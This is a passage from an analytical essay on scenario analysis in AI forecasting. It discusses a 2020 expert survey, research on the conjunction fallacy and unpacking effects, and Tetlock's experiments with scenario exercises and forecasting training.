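The panel also scored the research questions from the first round, two of which were about scenarios. One was what the most probable AI development scenarios are, and the other was how to identify the most plausible paths for various transformative AI technologies.

| Item | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis, as a method | 3.59 | 4.08 |
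| Question: most probable scenarios | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| Question: most plausible paths | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| Average of all methods | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The panel considered both questions important but hard to answer, and thought scenario analysis easy to carry out. These views are compatible, because a team can hold a workshop and produce four consistent stories without learning which is the most probable. None of the three institutional sets of scenarios, from Brussels, the OECD and the British government, attaches probabilities. The panel seems to have rated a method as feasible if people can use it, and a question as feasible if they can answer it.

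In an appendix, Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the scores for the two questions may indicate a consensus that scenario analysis is "important yet challenging". But the panel rated the method itself slightly less important and somewhat easier than the average method. The suggestion confuses the difficulty of the questions with the difficulty of doing scenario analysis. A ministry that relied on it might expect scenario work to be difficult but to show which future is likely, whereas the scores suggest that the work is relatively easy and may not show this.

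Scenario analysis scored 1.22 points higher on feasibility than the question about probable scenarios. That gap is almost three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance than the lead over tournaments. But part of it exists because the panel rated methods in general as more feasible than questions. Scenario analysis scored 0.20 above the average method and the question scored 0.49 below the average question, which leaves a gap of 0.69 points, or about 1.6 standard errors. The contrast is plausible and fits how scenario teams work, but the numbers alone don't prove it.

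Panel members may have had different reasons for rating the questions as more important than the method. Some may have wanted to know where AI is heading but doubted that they could learn this from scenario analysis. Others may have seen scenarios mainly as a way to communicate forecasts, and so scored them low as a forecasting method while still wanting governments to use them. The research agenda recommends studying scenario planning as a way to present forecasts to decision makers, and the panel rated the question of how forecasts can inform decision makers 4.54 for importance.

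### Who answered, and what they were asked

Ten of the 15 respondents had published on AI forecasting, and the other five were the platform builders. All 17 people who did not respond had published on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners seem overrepresented and that self-selection probably affected the results, though they consider the respondents broadly representative of the people they invited. Only one of the two invited specialists in foresight techniques, such as scenario planning, took part. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced the paper on LessWrong, a web forum with many members interested in AI risk, they wrote that most of the 15 respondents belonged to that community. People who use scenarios in business or government might have scored the method quite differently.

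The blanks in the spreadsheet are another source of bias. People may have skipped methods they didn't know or thought unimportant. If they skipped the unimportant ones, the remaining scores are too high. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to correct for the missing scores, but found their corrections insufficient. They also left one question out of the scoring by mistake, the general one about which forecasting targets matter most.

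The paper also does not define "importance" or "feasibility" for the raters. A method might be important because it predicts well, helps people prepare, or is used by too few researchers. "Scenario analysis" is just as broad. One rater may have pictured a two-axis workshop and another a map of fifty technologies with probabilities attached. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* tested its full questionnaire on six experts, who thought aloud as they completed it, and revised its severity thresholds as a result. A similar trial of the 2020 survey might have shown how differently forecasters understood its terms.

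Ross Gruetzemacher, the lead author, also had a stake in the subject. In 2019 he and Paradice had advocated scenario mapping, and he had proposed his own mapping technique in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*. There is no sign that this raised the score for scenario analysis, which was mediocre. His interests are more visible in the commentary, where the research agenda recommends his mapping techniques as a starting point for work on scenarios, and the discussion of hybrid methods cites his framework to support their high score. The paper also questions the low scores for expert judgment, partly because Tetlock had come to support such methods for AI. Readers can accept the scores in the table without accepting these interpretations.

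### Opinions about methods and evidence of accuracy

The survey measured what forecasters think of scenario analysis, and even a hundred careful raters could not have shown whether it improves anybody's forecasts or plans. The good reputation of Delphi surveys rests on answers that researchers can check, so it doesn't support the 3.59 rating for scenario analysis, which no future event can confirm. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reports that the Delphi technique is usually more accurate than averaged individual judgments or unstructured group discussions when experts estimate known quantities or make near-term forecasts. The review mentions only one study of the technique's long-term accuracy, a 30-year exercise about the mental health profession in the United States.

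*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, by the research group AI Impacts, compared experts' forecasts of AI milestones with what had happened. As a test, the author randomly swapped the forecast dates among the milestones, which gave a Brier score of 0.31. The author took the result as slight evidence that the experts had known which areas of AI would advance fastest. Scenarios without probabilities would need another kind of study, such as one comparing the forecasts of people who have worked through scenarios with those of people who haven't.

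The panel, whose members worked on forecasting AI, gave the question of how natural language processing affects AI capabilities 3.34 for importance, which placed it in the bottom quarter. Language models have since driven much of the progress in AI, so the score shows how even specialists' judgments of importance can become outdated. The low score may partly reflect the question's wording, since the panel tended to prefer general questions to specific ones.

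The panel seems to have known how little evidence there was. It gave the highest importance score in the survey, 4.62, to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress. The question of how effectively existing methods such as prediction markets and the Delphi technique forecast technology scored 4.14 for importance and 4.02 for feasibility. Forecasters who already knew which methods worked would have had little reason to rate these questions so highly. No direct successor to the survey appears to have asked AI forecasters to rate their methods again. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called for systematic comparisons between the predictions of influential AI models of the future and actual outcomes.

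Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a way to study scenario analysis directly. Several groups of doctoral students in AI would apply an established scenario method to subjects such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, looking one or two years ahead, while researchers documented how each group was led. The main aim was to improve the method, but the short horizon would also let researchers compare the scenarios with events soon afterwards. If they added groups that made forecasts about the same subjects without writing scenarios first, they could find out whether writing scenarios made the students' probabilities better or worse.

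## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

There is a well-known argument that writing scenarios first would make those students' probabilities worse:

1. Adding a detail to a story can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.
2. Adding a detail often raises the probability that people give the story.
3. So people who judge the future by detailed scenarios will tend to overestimate how likely those scenarios are.

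Probability theory proves that adding detail to a story can't make it more likely. The claim that added detail makes a story seem more likely rests on experiments, many of them with students, and Tetlock later tested it on political experts. The conclusion that detailed scenarios make people's estimates worse also depends on an unstated assumption about how accurate those estimates were before people heard the story.

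### Eight likely steps

The product rule gives the probability that two events both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and multiplying P(A) by it can't give more than P(A). A story that contains both events is therefore at most as probable as A alone, whether or not the events influence each other. Each added event lowers the story's probability unless that event is certain to follow from the earlier ones.

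The invented hospital story has five steps, from the first AI-written discharge letters to a time when few junior doctors can write one. If each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. An author who wants a livelier story might add that a patient dies after a faulty letter, that newspapers take up the case, and that a minister promises an inquiry. If each of these is also 80 percent likely given the earlier steps, the chance that all eight happen is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. A reader who checks the steps one at a time would find each of them likely, even though the chance that they all happen drops below half by the fourth step, to 41 percent.

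Critics of scenarios can misuse this calculation by ignoring that each step's probability depends on the earlier steps. The 80 percent chance that insurers begin to require AI-written letters assumes that costs have fallen and rivals have copied the idea. Without those assumptions, 30 percent might be a sensible estimate. A critic who multiplied by 30 percent instead of 80 would make the story look less than half as likely as it is.

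### Adding a cause

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well each answer fits their picture of Linda and use that as its probability. When they left out the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost nobody made the mistake.

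The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the answer to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of another 75 students, 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. In a separate test that didn't mention probability, students could win $25 if a sequence they had picked came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65 percent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't come up without it.

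Scenario writers mostly add causes, unlike the detail that Linda is a feminist, which doesn't cause her to work in a bank. Tversky and Kahneman tested causes as well. They asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man instead, only 29 percent made the same error. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have misled people more than the extra detail itself.

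To study forecasts, Tversky and Kahneman gave one group an outcome alone and another group the same outcome with a cause. In April 1982 they questioned 245 Canadian students. That July they put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. The percentages are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers can't dominate.

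| Event in 1983 | Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations completely (cause: the Soviet Union invades Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 percent (cause: oil prices rise dramatically) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| More than 1,000 people drown in a flood in North America (cause: an earthquake in California) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

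The forecasters gave an invasion followed by a break in relations more than three times the probability of a break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and that the high answer raises their estimate for the whole story. They think the effect was smaller for oil because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices. In a similar problem about a murder suspect, they concluded that a motive raises the judged probability of a crime most when it is plausible but not obvious. Good scenario writers look for such causes, so readers may overestimate the probability of a story more when its writer is more skilled at finding them.

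But even the forecasters who read about Poland gave the story a probability of less than half a percent on average. The two groups' averages differ by a third of a percentage point, which is less than the step from 0.1 to 0.5 percent on the answer scale. Tversky and Kahneman also write that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how common such errors are elsewhere. They mention earlier experiments in which people generally overestimated the probability of combined events compared with the product rule, which is closer to the evidence needed for the argument.

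### Imagining an outcome

Merely imagining an event may make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll had undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Earlier studies had shown that explaining an event makes it seem more likely, supposedly because people build causal links to it. Carroll's simpler proposal was that an event seems more likely once it is easy to imagine.

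Carroll's students all judged the same election, so none of them broke the conjunction rule. His result matters for scenarios because imagining an outcome changed how likely the students thought it was. A reader may forget most of the hospital story's details and still believe more firmly that junior doctors will stop writing letters. We can't tell from the experiment whether the students who imagined Carter winning were too confident or the others not confident enough.

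### Listing the routes

In the standard theory of probability, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people's judgments attach to descriptions of events. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the formula. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence a person sees for description A, and s(B) the strength she sees for the alternative B, the probability she gives A is

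P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory assumes that a general description gets less support than a list of the cases it covers, either because people forget some of the cases or because naming a case gives it more weight. Listing the cases therefore raises the judged probability, which is called the unpacking effect. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from "natural causes".

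Suppose four outcomes are possible and the evidence for each has a strength of 1. A person who judges the probability of one outcome while considering the other three separately will answer 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent. If she lumps the other three together as "anything else", the evidence for them may have a combined strength of only 2, and she will answer 1 / (1 + 2), or 33 percent. If she does this for each outcome, her answers add up to 133 percent. With only two outcomes there is nothing to lump together, and the answers should add up to 100 percent.

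Doctors' judgments follow this pattern. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them about one outcome. On average they gave a 14 percent chance that he would die in hospital, 26 percent that he would leave but die within a year, 55 percent that he would live between one and ten years, and 69 percent that he would live more than ten, which adds up to 164 percent. When 149 medical students in Toronto judged only whether he would survive his stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99 percent.

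A ministry that asked different readers for the probability of each of its four scenarios for 2032 could easily get a total above 100 percent. It could require each reader's probabilities to total 100 percent, but the choice of scenarios would still affect the answers. Redelmeier and colleagues told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford that a patient with abdominal pain had exactly one condition, so their probabilities had to total 100 percent. Half of the doctors gave probabilities to two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which got 50 percent. The other half had a list that named three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" got 69 percent in total, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31 percent with the shorter list and 16 percent with the longer one.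 In a set of scenarios, "none of the above" covers every future that nobody wrote up, and readers will probably give it too low a probability.

More evidence can lead people to overestimate probabilities further. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people estimated the probability that each of five murder suspects was guilty. When the researchers added information that implicated every suspect more strongly, the total of the five probabilities rose further above 100 percent. People apparently think less about the alternatives when the case in front of them looks strong, which suggests that a set of scenarios argued in detail could produce larger totals than a set of brief ones.

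Listing routes to an event is easily confused with adding details to a story, because scenario authors do both. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that a government will order a halt to the training of the largest AI systems before 2030. She then gives a 10 percent chance each to a halt triggered by an accident, a theft, a treaty and a court ruling. If any halt must have exactly one of these triggers, her answers imply a 40 percent chance of a halt. Listing the triggers hasn't made a halt more likely, so she has to raise the 20 percent, lower the 10 percents, or do some of both, and she can't determine which from the arithmetic alone.

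If the routes can occur together, she may not have contradicted herself. For four independent routes at 10 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, because some futures contain more than one route. If the routes tended to occur together, that chance could be 20 percent, or only 10 percent if they always did. Adding up the probabilities of overlapping scenarios therefore overestimates the probability of the outcome they share.

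A story in which an accident leads to a treaty and the treaty leads to a halt describes a more specific event than "a halt", so its true probability is lower, even if it seems higher. A single scenario narrows an event in this way, while several scenarios with the same ending break the event down into different ways it could happen.

### The story and its outcome

An outcome can be likely even if a particular story leading to it is not. In the eight-step version, the hospital story has a probability of 17 percent, but junior doctors could lose the skill in other ways. Medical schools might stop teaching it, or a software company might include the letters in a package that hospitals buy anyway. The probability of the outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate ways it can happen. If there were five other ways, each with a 10 percent chance, and no two of the six could occur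 together, the total would be 67 percent. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps shows that the story is unlikely, but not that the outcome is. A reader can doubt the sequence of events in AI 2027 and still expect very rapid progress.

Scenarios can also lead people to overlook a likely outcome. In the hospital example, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of the eight steps fails, but no single step has more than a 20 percent chance of failing, and a story in which some unspecified step fails is dull. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios will favour the success of a plan over an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. They consider scenarios highly misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities, but accept them as a way to stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on a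 probability.

### Estimates that start too low

Another possible explanation for the Polish example is that forecasters who read only about a break in relations didn't think of an invasion of Poland, while those who also read about an invasion realised it was a serious possibility. In that case the first group lacked imagination, and the second wasn't necessarily gullible. The two averages are inconsistent, but that doesn't establish which was further from the truth.

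Suppose the real chance of a break in 1983 was 2 percent, and half of that came from cases in which Poland was invaded. The full story, an invasion and a break, then had a probability of 1 percent. Both groups guessed too low, but the forecasters who read the story came closer than those who didn't. If the real chance of a break was only 0.14 percent, the story's probability was at most that, and its readers' estimate was more than three times too high. The argument against detailed scenarios therefore depends on the assumption that people's estimates were not already much too low before they read the story.

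Researchers can check this in some fields. The Tel Aviv physicians' average estimate for each of the four outcomes was higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature, so they were overestimating. Nobody has such frequencies for most of the events in AI scenarios. Reading that a stolen AI model could lead to a halt in training might improve a reader's estimate if she had never considered the possibility, but if she had already allowed for it, she would probably end up counting it too heavily.

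Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking to reduce overconfidence. A doctor who is sure of one diagnosis should list the alternatives by name, because people give too little weight to a vague "something else". Such a list can also change decisions. The researchers described a woman with fever and headache to 148 medical students. Among students told that sinusitis was one possibility among many, 20 percent would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32 percent of those who also saw four other diagnoses named. By the same logic, a planner who finds one AI scenario too convincing should write others that end differently rather than add detail to the first.

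Listing an outcome's causes doesn't always make it seem more likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, found that the outcome seems less likely when each cause comes with its own small probability. In one experiment, 390 people read that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some read about one kind of flea, some about seven kinds, and some about seven kinds with a separate percentage for each, such as 8 percent. Across their experiments, the separate percentages made the outcome seem less likely, even when people could see the total. Karmarkar and Kupor think people do something closer to averaging the small probabilities than adding them. A scenario author who gives a probability for each route to an outcome might therefore make readers think the outcome less likely than she does.

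### When people make fewer errors

The conjunction fallacy becomes much rarer when people can see that one group is part of another. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. The share of students who gave the second group the higher figure changed greatly with the wording of the question.

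| How the question was put | Students who made the error | Number of students |
|---|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% | 147 |
| As percentages, also asking how many men were over 55 | 31% | 159 |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% | 117 |
| As numbers out of 100 men, also asking how many were over 55 | 11% | 360 |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when problems are worded in terms of frequencies. Collins, who reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme but much less with his attempt to discredit the original findings. In the heart-attack problem, a quarter of the students still made the error when the only change was to frequency wording.

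Training in statistics helps too. In a version of the Linda problem where people rated both statements, 36 percent of 64 graduate students with several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82 percent of 119 undergraduates. But training made no difference when each person judged only one statement, because nobody could notice the contradiction. Readers of a scenario are usually in that position, since they see the full story and nobody asks them to judge its outcome alone.

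There is also only one future, so readers can't count cases as they can count men in a survey. They could still imagine 100 futures and ask in how many of them the hospital chain adopts the letters, in how many of those costs fall, and so on. If each step happened in 80 percent of the remaining futures, the counts would be 80, 64, 51, 41, 33, 26, 21 and 17. This makes the falling probability easy to see, but imagining futures may not correct people's judgments as well as counting men did. A reader who is wrong about the individual steps will also still be wrong about the whole story.

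## Tetlock's experiments with scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock tested how detailed scenarios affect political experts by running scenario exercises with some of the participants in his long-running study of forecasting. He describes the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in the chapter "Are We Open-minded Enough to Acknowledge the Limits of Open-mindedness?"

### Foxes and hedgehogs

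Tetlock began testing experts after watching political advisers explain away their mistakes about the Soviet Union. In a 2007 public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock recalled that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent, and neither side seemed to learn from being wrong.

Tetlock's main study ran for almost 20 years. The experts in it typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For each question, they rated the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts barely beat a forecaster who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple rules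 that projected the recent past into the future.

Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Tetlock described two styles using names borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine ideas that may conflict. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. They also revised their estimates more after a surprise, moving them about 59 percent as far as probability theory required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs.

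Tetlock also compared specialists with "dilettantes", his name for experts answering questions outside their own field. According to a review of the book by the investment research site CXO Advisory, forecasters generally overestimated the probability of change and underestimated that of the status quo, and specialists did this more than dilettantes. Both patterns appeared in ordinary forecasts, before anyone had worked through a scenario.

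### Canada and Japan

An expert who is too sure of one outcome might become less sure after imagining others. Scenario consultants offer businesses this remedy by asking them to imagine a wider range of futures than usual and to write full stories about how each could happen, according to a passage from Tetlock's book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2006). If the remedy worked, it should have helped hedgehogs most, because they dismissed alternatives too quickly.

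Tetlock tried scenario exercises on two subjects, the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The Canadian exercise took place around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. The experts first gave probabilities for whether the country would break up or not, and these added up to 1, as they should. They then had to give a probability to each of many more specific possibilities, which combined separatist successes at elections, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony.

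These more detailed probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. The average for foxes was 2.09, which implies that about two of the futures would happen when only one could. Tetlock also found that the excess was larger for specialists than for dilettantes, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. Foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. Neither Econlib nor Collins gives the number of experts who took part, which matters because a few very high totals could produce averages like these in a small group.

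The unpacking effect should push the total above 1. Tetlock describes a person who starts with the vague idea of Canada's disintegration and explores it step by step. Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. As the story grows, "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and the other possibilities become harder to keep in mind.

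This may explain why specialists and foxes did worse. A specialist on Canada knows enough about Alberta's quarrels with Ottawa to make the story convincing, while a dilettante has little to add. Foxes tend to take unfamiliar ideas seriously, which helps when the ideas come from the news. But in a scenario exercise the ideas come from a list on a form, and being on the list isn't evidence that an event will happen. Hedgehogs dismissed the strange hypotheticals, so their errors were smaller.

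The number of possibilities also affects the total. If each of the four factors in the Canadian exercise had only two values, there would be 16 combinations. Someone who gave each combination 10 percent would probably feel cautious, but the total would be 160 percent. In the main study, experts rated outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. If participants in this exercise used the same scale and kept to whole numbers, 10 percent was the lowest answer they could give to anything they thought possible, so some of the excess over 100 percent would come from the scale.

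### Making the probabilities add up

Organisers of such exercises often ask people at the end to adjust their probabilities to total 1, as Tetlock did. If the exercise had raised all the probabilities by the same proportion, this adjustment would have restored the experts' first answers. But the foxes' adjusted probabilities tended to differ from their first answers, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

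An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a fox first gives Canada a 15 percent chance of breaking up and an 85 percent chance of staying together. After working through the scenarios, she gives the various break-ups a total of 60 percent and the various ways of staying together a total of 90 percent. These add up to 150 percent, so she divides both by 1.5, which leaves 40 percent for a break-up and 60 percent for staying together.

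| Stage | Probability of a break-up | Brier score if Canada survives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 15% | 0.02 |
| After the exercise | 60% | 0.36 |
| After adjusting the total to 100% | 40% | 0.16 |

The adjustment removes more than half of the penalty, but she still scores much worse than she did before the exercise. It makes her answers consistent but doesn't show which ones she had raised too far. Her probabilities for the scenarios of change grew fourfold, while those for the scenarios in which Canada survived hardly grew, which exaggerates the pattern Tetlock found.

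The exercises also failed to open the minds of hedgehogs, who most needed it. Collins concludes that advocates of scenarios should consider the possible harm to some forecasters, and extends the warning to the related techniques of imagining in advance that a plan has failed and appointing a team to attack it.

### Imagining a different past

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to believe that they saw it coming. Many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what later happened than they had. The bias prevents people from learning from bad forecasts because they don't remember making them. Tetlock found that some scenario exercises reduced it. Experts who imagined how events could have gone differently saw the actual outcome as less inevitable.

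Suppose an expert said in 1988 that the Soviet Union had a 20 percent chance of collapsing within five years, and in 1993 remembers having said 50 percent. She then works through a story in which hardliners keep power. The story makes it easier to imagine the Soviet Union surviving, and she now remembers having said 30 percent, which is closer to her actual forecast.

Whether a vivid story helps or harms again depends on the judgments people start with. People looking back give too little weight to what didn't happen, so the story corrects that error. In the Canadian exercise, however, the stories raised people's probability estimates for events that never happened.

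Too much scenario thinking can also distort judgments of the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics think about history. Experts strongly committed to a general theory tended to reject the idea that an outcome they could explain had almost turned out differently. Imagining alternatives could make experts more open to that idea, but the more effort they put into imagining them, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many alternatives.

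Tetlock still thinks that good forecasters need this kind of imagination. He said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that forecasting skill is correlated with how people think about ways the past could have gone differently.

### A randomised test of scenario training

In 2011, Tetlock got the chance to test scenario thinking on many more questions. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, sponsored a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers belonged to one group, the Good Judgment Project, which built experiments into the contest.

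In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues describe the tournament's first two years. At the start of the first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. The volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, worked alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in teams. Over the year they gave probabilities on 85 questions that were later scored, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

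Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities, question their assumptions, identify the main causes and draw decision trees. They also learned to describe best and worst cases and to estimate a range that would contain the result 95 percent of the time. The scenario training resembled training that intelligence analysts already received.

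Probability training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, to extend trends where that made sense, and to watch for common errors such as overconfidence.

The project used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, this doubles the score used so far, so somebody who always answers 50 percent gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. Lower scores are still better. The averages below are calculated from the published first-year scores and give equal weight to people who worked alone, people who saw others' forecasts, and teams.

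| Training | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, Mellers and colleagues found that volunteers with scenario training scored better than those with no training but worse than those with probability training. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first about once in a thousand experiments, and one as large as the second about once in forty. Because the volunteers chose which questions to answer, the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question. Training also reduced overconfidence, though all three groups remained somewhat overconfident.

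The advantage of scenario training seems to come mainly from the first week, when people had little news about a question. Considering several possibilities may have kept them from settling on an answer too early. Later, the news ruled possibilities out. In teams, people with scenario training did slightly worse in the last week than people without training, averaging 0.24 against 0.22 (lower is better). But these averages aren't corrected for the choice of questions, and differences of one or two hundredths could easily be chance.

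The evidence that probability training beats scenario training is weaker than the evidence that it beats no training. In a later analysis, members of the project included only people who had tried more than 30 questions. The 119 with probability training and the 113 with scenario training both averaged 0.38, compared with 0.42 for the 152 without training. Scenario training beat no training in both analyses, but it did worse than probability training only in the earlier, larger one.

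### Why the two results differ

Scenario exercises made Tetlock's foxes less accurate, but scenario training made the tournament's volunteers more accurate. The main reason may be that the training's designers knew about the earlier failure. They explicitly warned people against predicting too much change and against giving a complete set of alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 1, both errors Tetlock had found in his earlier exercises.

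The Canadian experts and the volunteers also answered in different formats. The experts gave a probability to each of many specific futures, while the volunteers usually gave only the chance that an event would happen before a certain date. The chance that it wouldn't was the remainder, so their answers to a yes-or-no question always added up to 100 percent. They could still give a vivid possibility too much weight, but they couldn't do so for every possibility at once.

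The experiment can't show which part of the training helped. The volunteers might have gained from imagining more futures or from the warnings, which might have worked equally well without any scenarios. To find out, researchers would need one group that received only the warnings and another that wrote scenarios without them. The training may also have made people more diligent, but Mellers and colleagues found that its benefit remained after they controlled for how early people forecast and how often they updated.

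The project compared scenario training with probability training only in its first year, then combined them into one course in the second. In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters to mark which of the course's principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar past events were more accurate than others. Forecasts that took account of wildcards and accidents, the principle closest to imagining scenarios, were neither more nor less accurate. The forecasters chose which principles to use, so they may have applied the wildcards principle to harder questions.

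### Objections to the early exercises

Tetlock's evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy rests on very few outcomes. One was whether Canada would break up, and it stayed together. But Quebec's voters rejected independence by just 50.6 to 49.4 percent in October 1995, so an expert who raised her estimate of the chance of a break-up may have been responding sensibly to a real danger. If the true chance had been 40 percent, a forecaster who said 40 percent would still have had a 60 percent chance of scoring worse than one who said 15 percent.

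One question from the tournament shows how misleading a single outcome can be. Forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the rate of such events in comparable periods, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. That result alone would suggest that training does harm, but trained people did better over the year.

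Defenders of scenarios can't rely too heavily on the narrow referendum result, though. Tetlock's experts often excused their bad forecasts by saying that the event had nearly happened, but Collins observes that almost none of them offered the same excuse to other people whose predictions had failed. The narrow result also doesn't justify probabilities that add up to 2.09, since only one of the alternatives could happen. That error would be just as large if Canada had broken up, so the evidence that scenarios make probabilities inconsistent is much stronger than the evidence that they make forecasts less accurate.

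Another reply is that organisers can require the probabilities to add up to 1. A planner who wants probabilities for four scenarios should insist on this, but Tetlock's procedure included it and foxes still lost accuracy. It works best if people also look back at their estimates from before the exercise and ask what they have learned since. If the only new thing is a story, they have little reason to change their estimates much.

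The exercises also may not closely resemble professional scenario work. In a typical workshop, a group spends days on a handful of scenarios about a decision it has to make, and often gives no probabilities. Tetlock's experts had to put numbers on many combinations of events, and Collins notes that experts in the wider study were filling in surveys with little at stake. A professional facilitator could fairly object that she would never ask clients to do what Tetlock tested. But without numbers, nobody will notice if her clients leave the workshop with an exaggerated idea of how likely each scenario is.

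Some people who work with scenarios see a similar danger in their own field. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with the scenario researcher Peter Scoblic, includes the complaint that practitioners sometimes talk as if nothing could be known about the future. That attitude would make it hard to reject any scenario as too unlikely, which the experts in the Canadian exercise needed to do.

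The tournament resembles professional practice in that intelligence analysts receive similar training and the questions mattered to a government. But its questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and for 418 at most. Someone judging scenarios of AI in 2035 will get no comparable feedback and has fewer similar past events to start from. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner advise people planning beyond the range of useful forecasts to imagine several unpleasant surprises and consider how they would respond. For questions that forecasters can answer, Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probabilities in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021).

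## The case for planning with scenarios that carry no probabilities

Many planners would accept that stories distorted the probabilities in Tetlock's scenario exercises, but reply that they never ask for probabilities. They can argue that nobody has yet shown long-range probabilities about AI to be calibrated, so writing "15 percent" beside a scenario makes a guess look like a measurement. A planner does not need the number if she chooses a plan that works acceptably in many different futures. Scenarios also make her consider futures she would otherwise have neglected.

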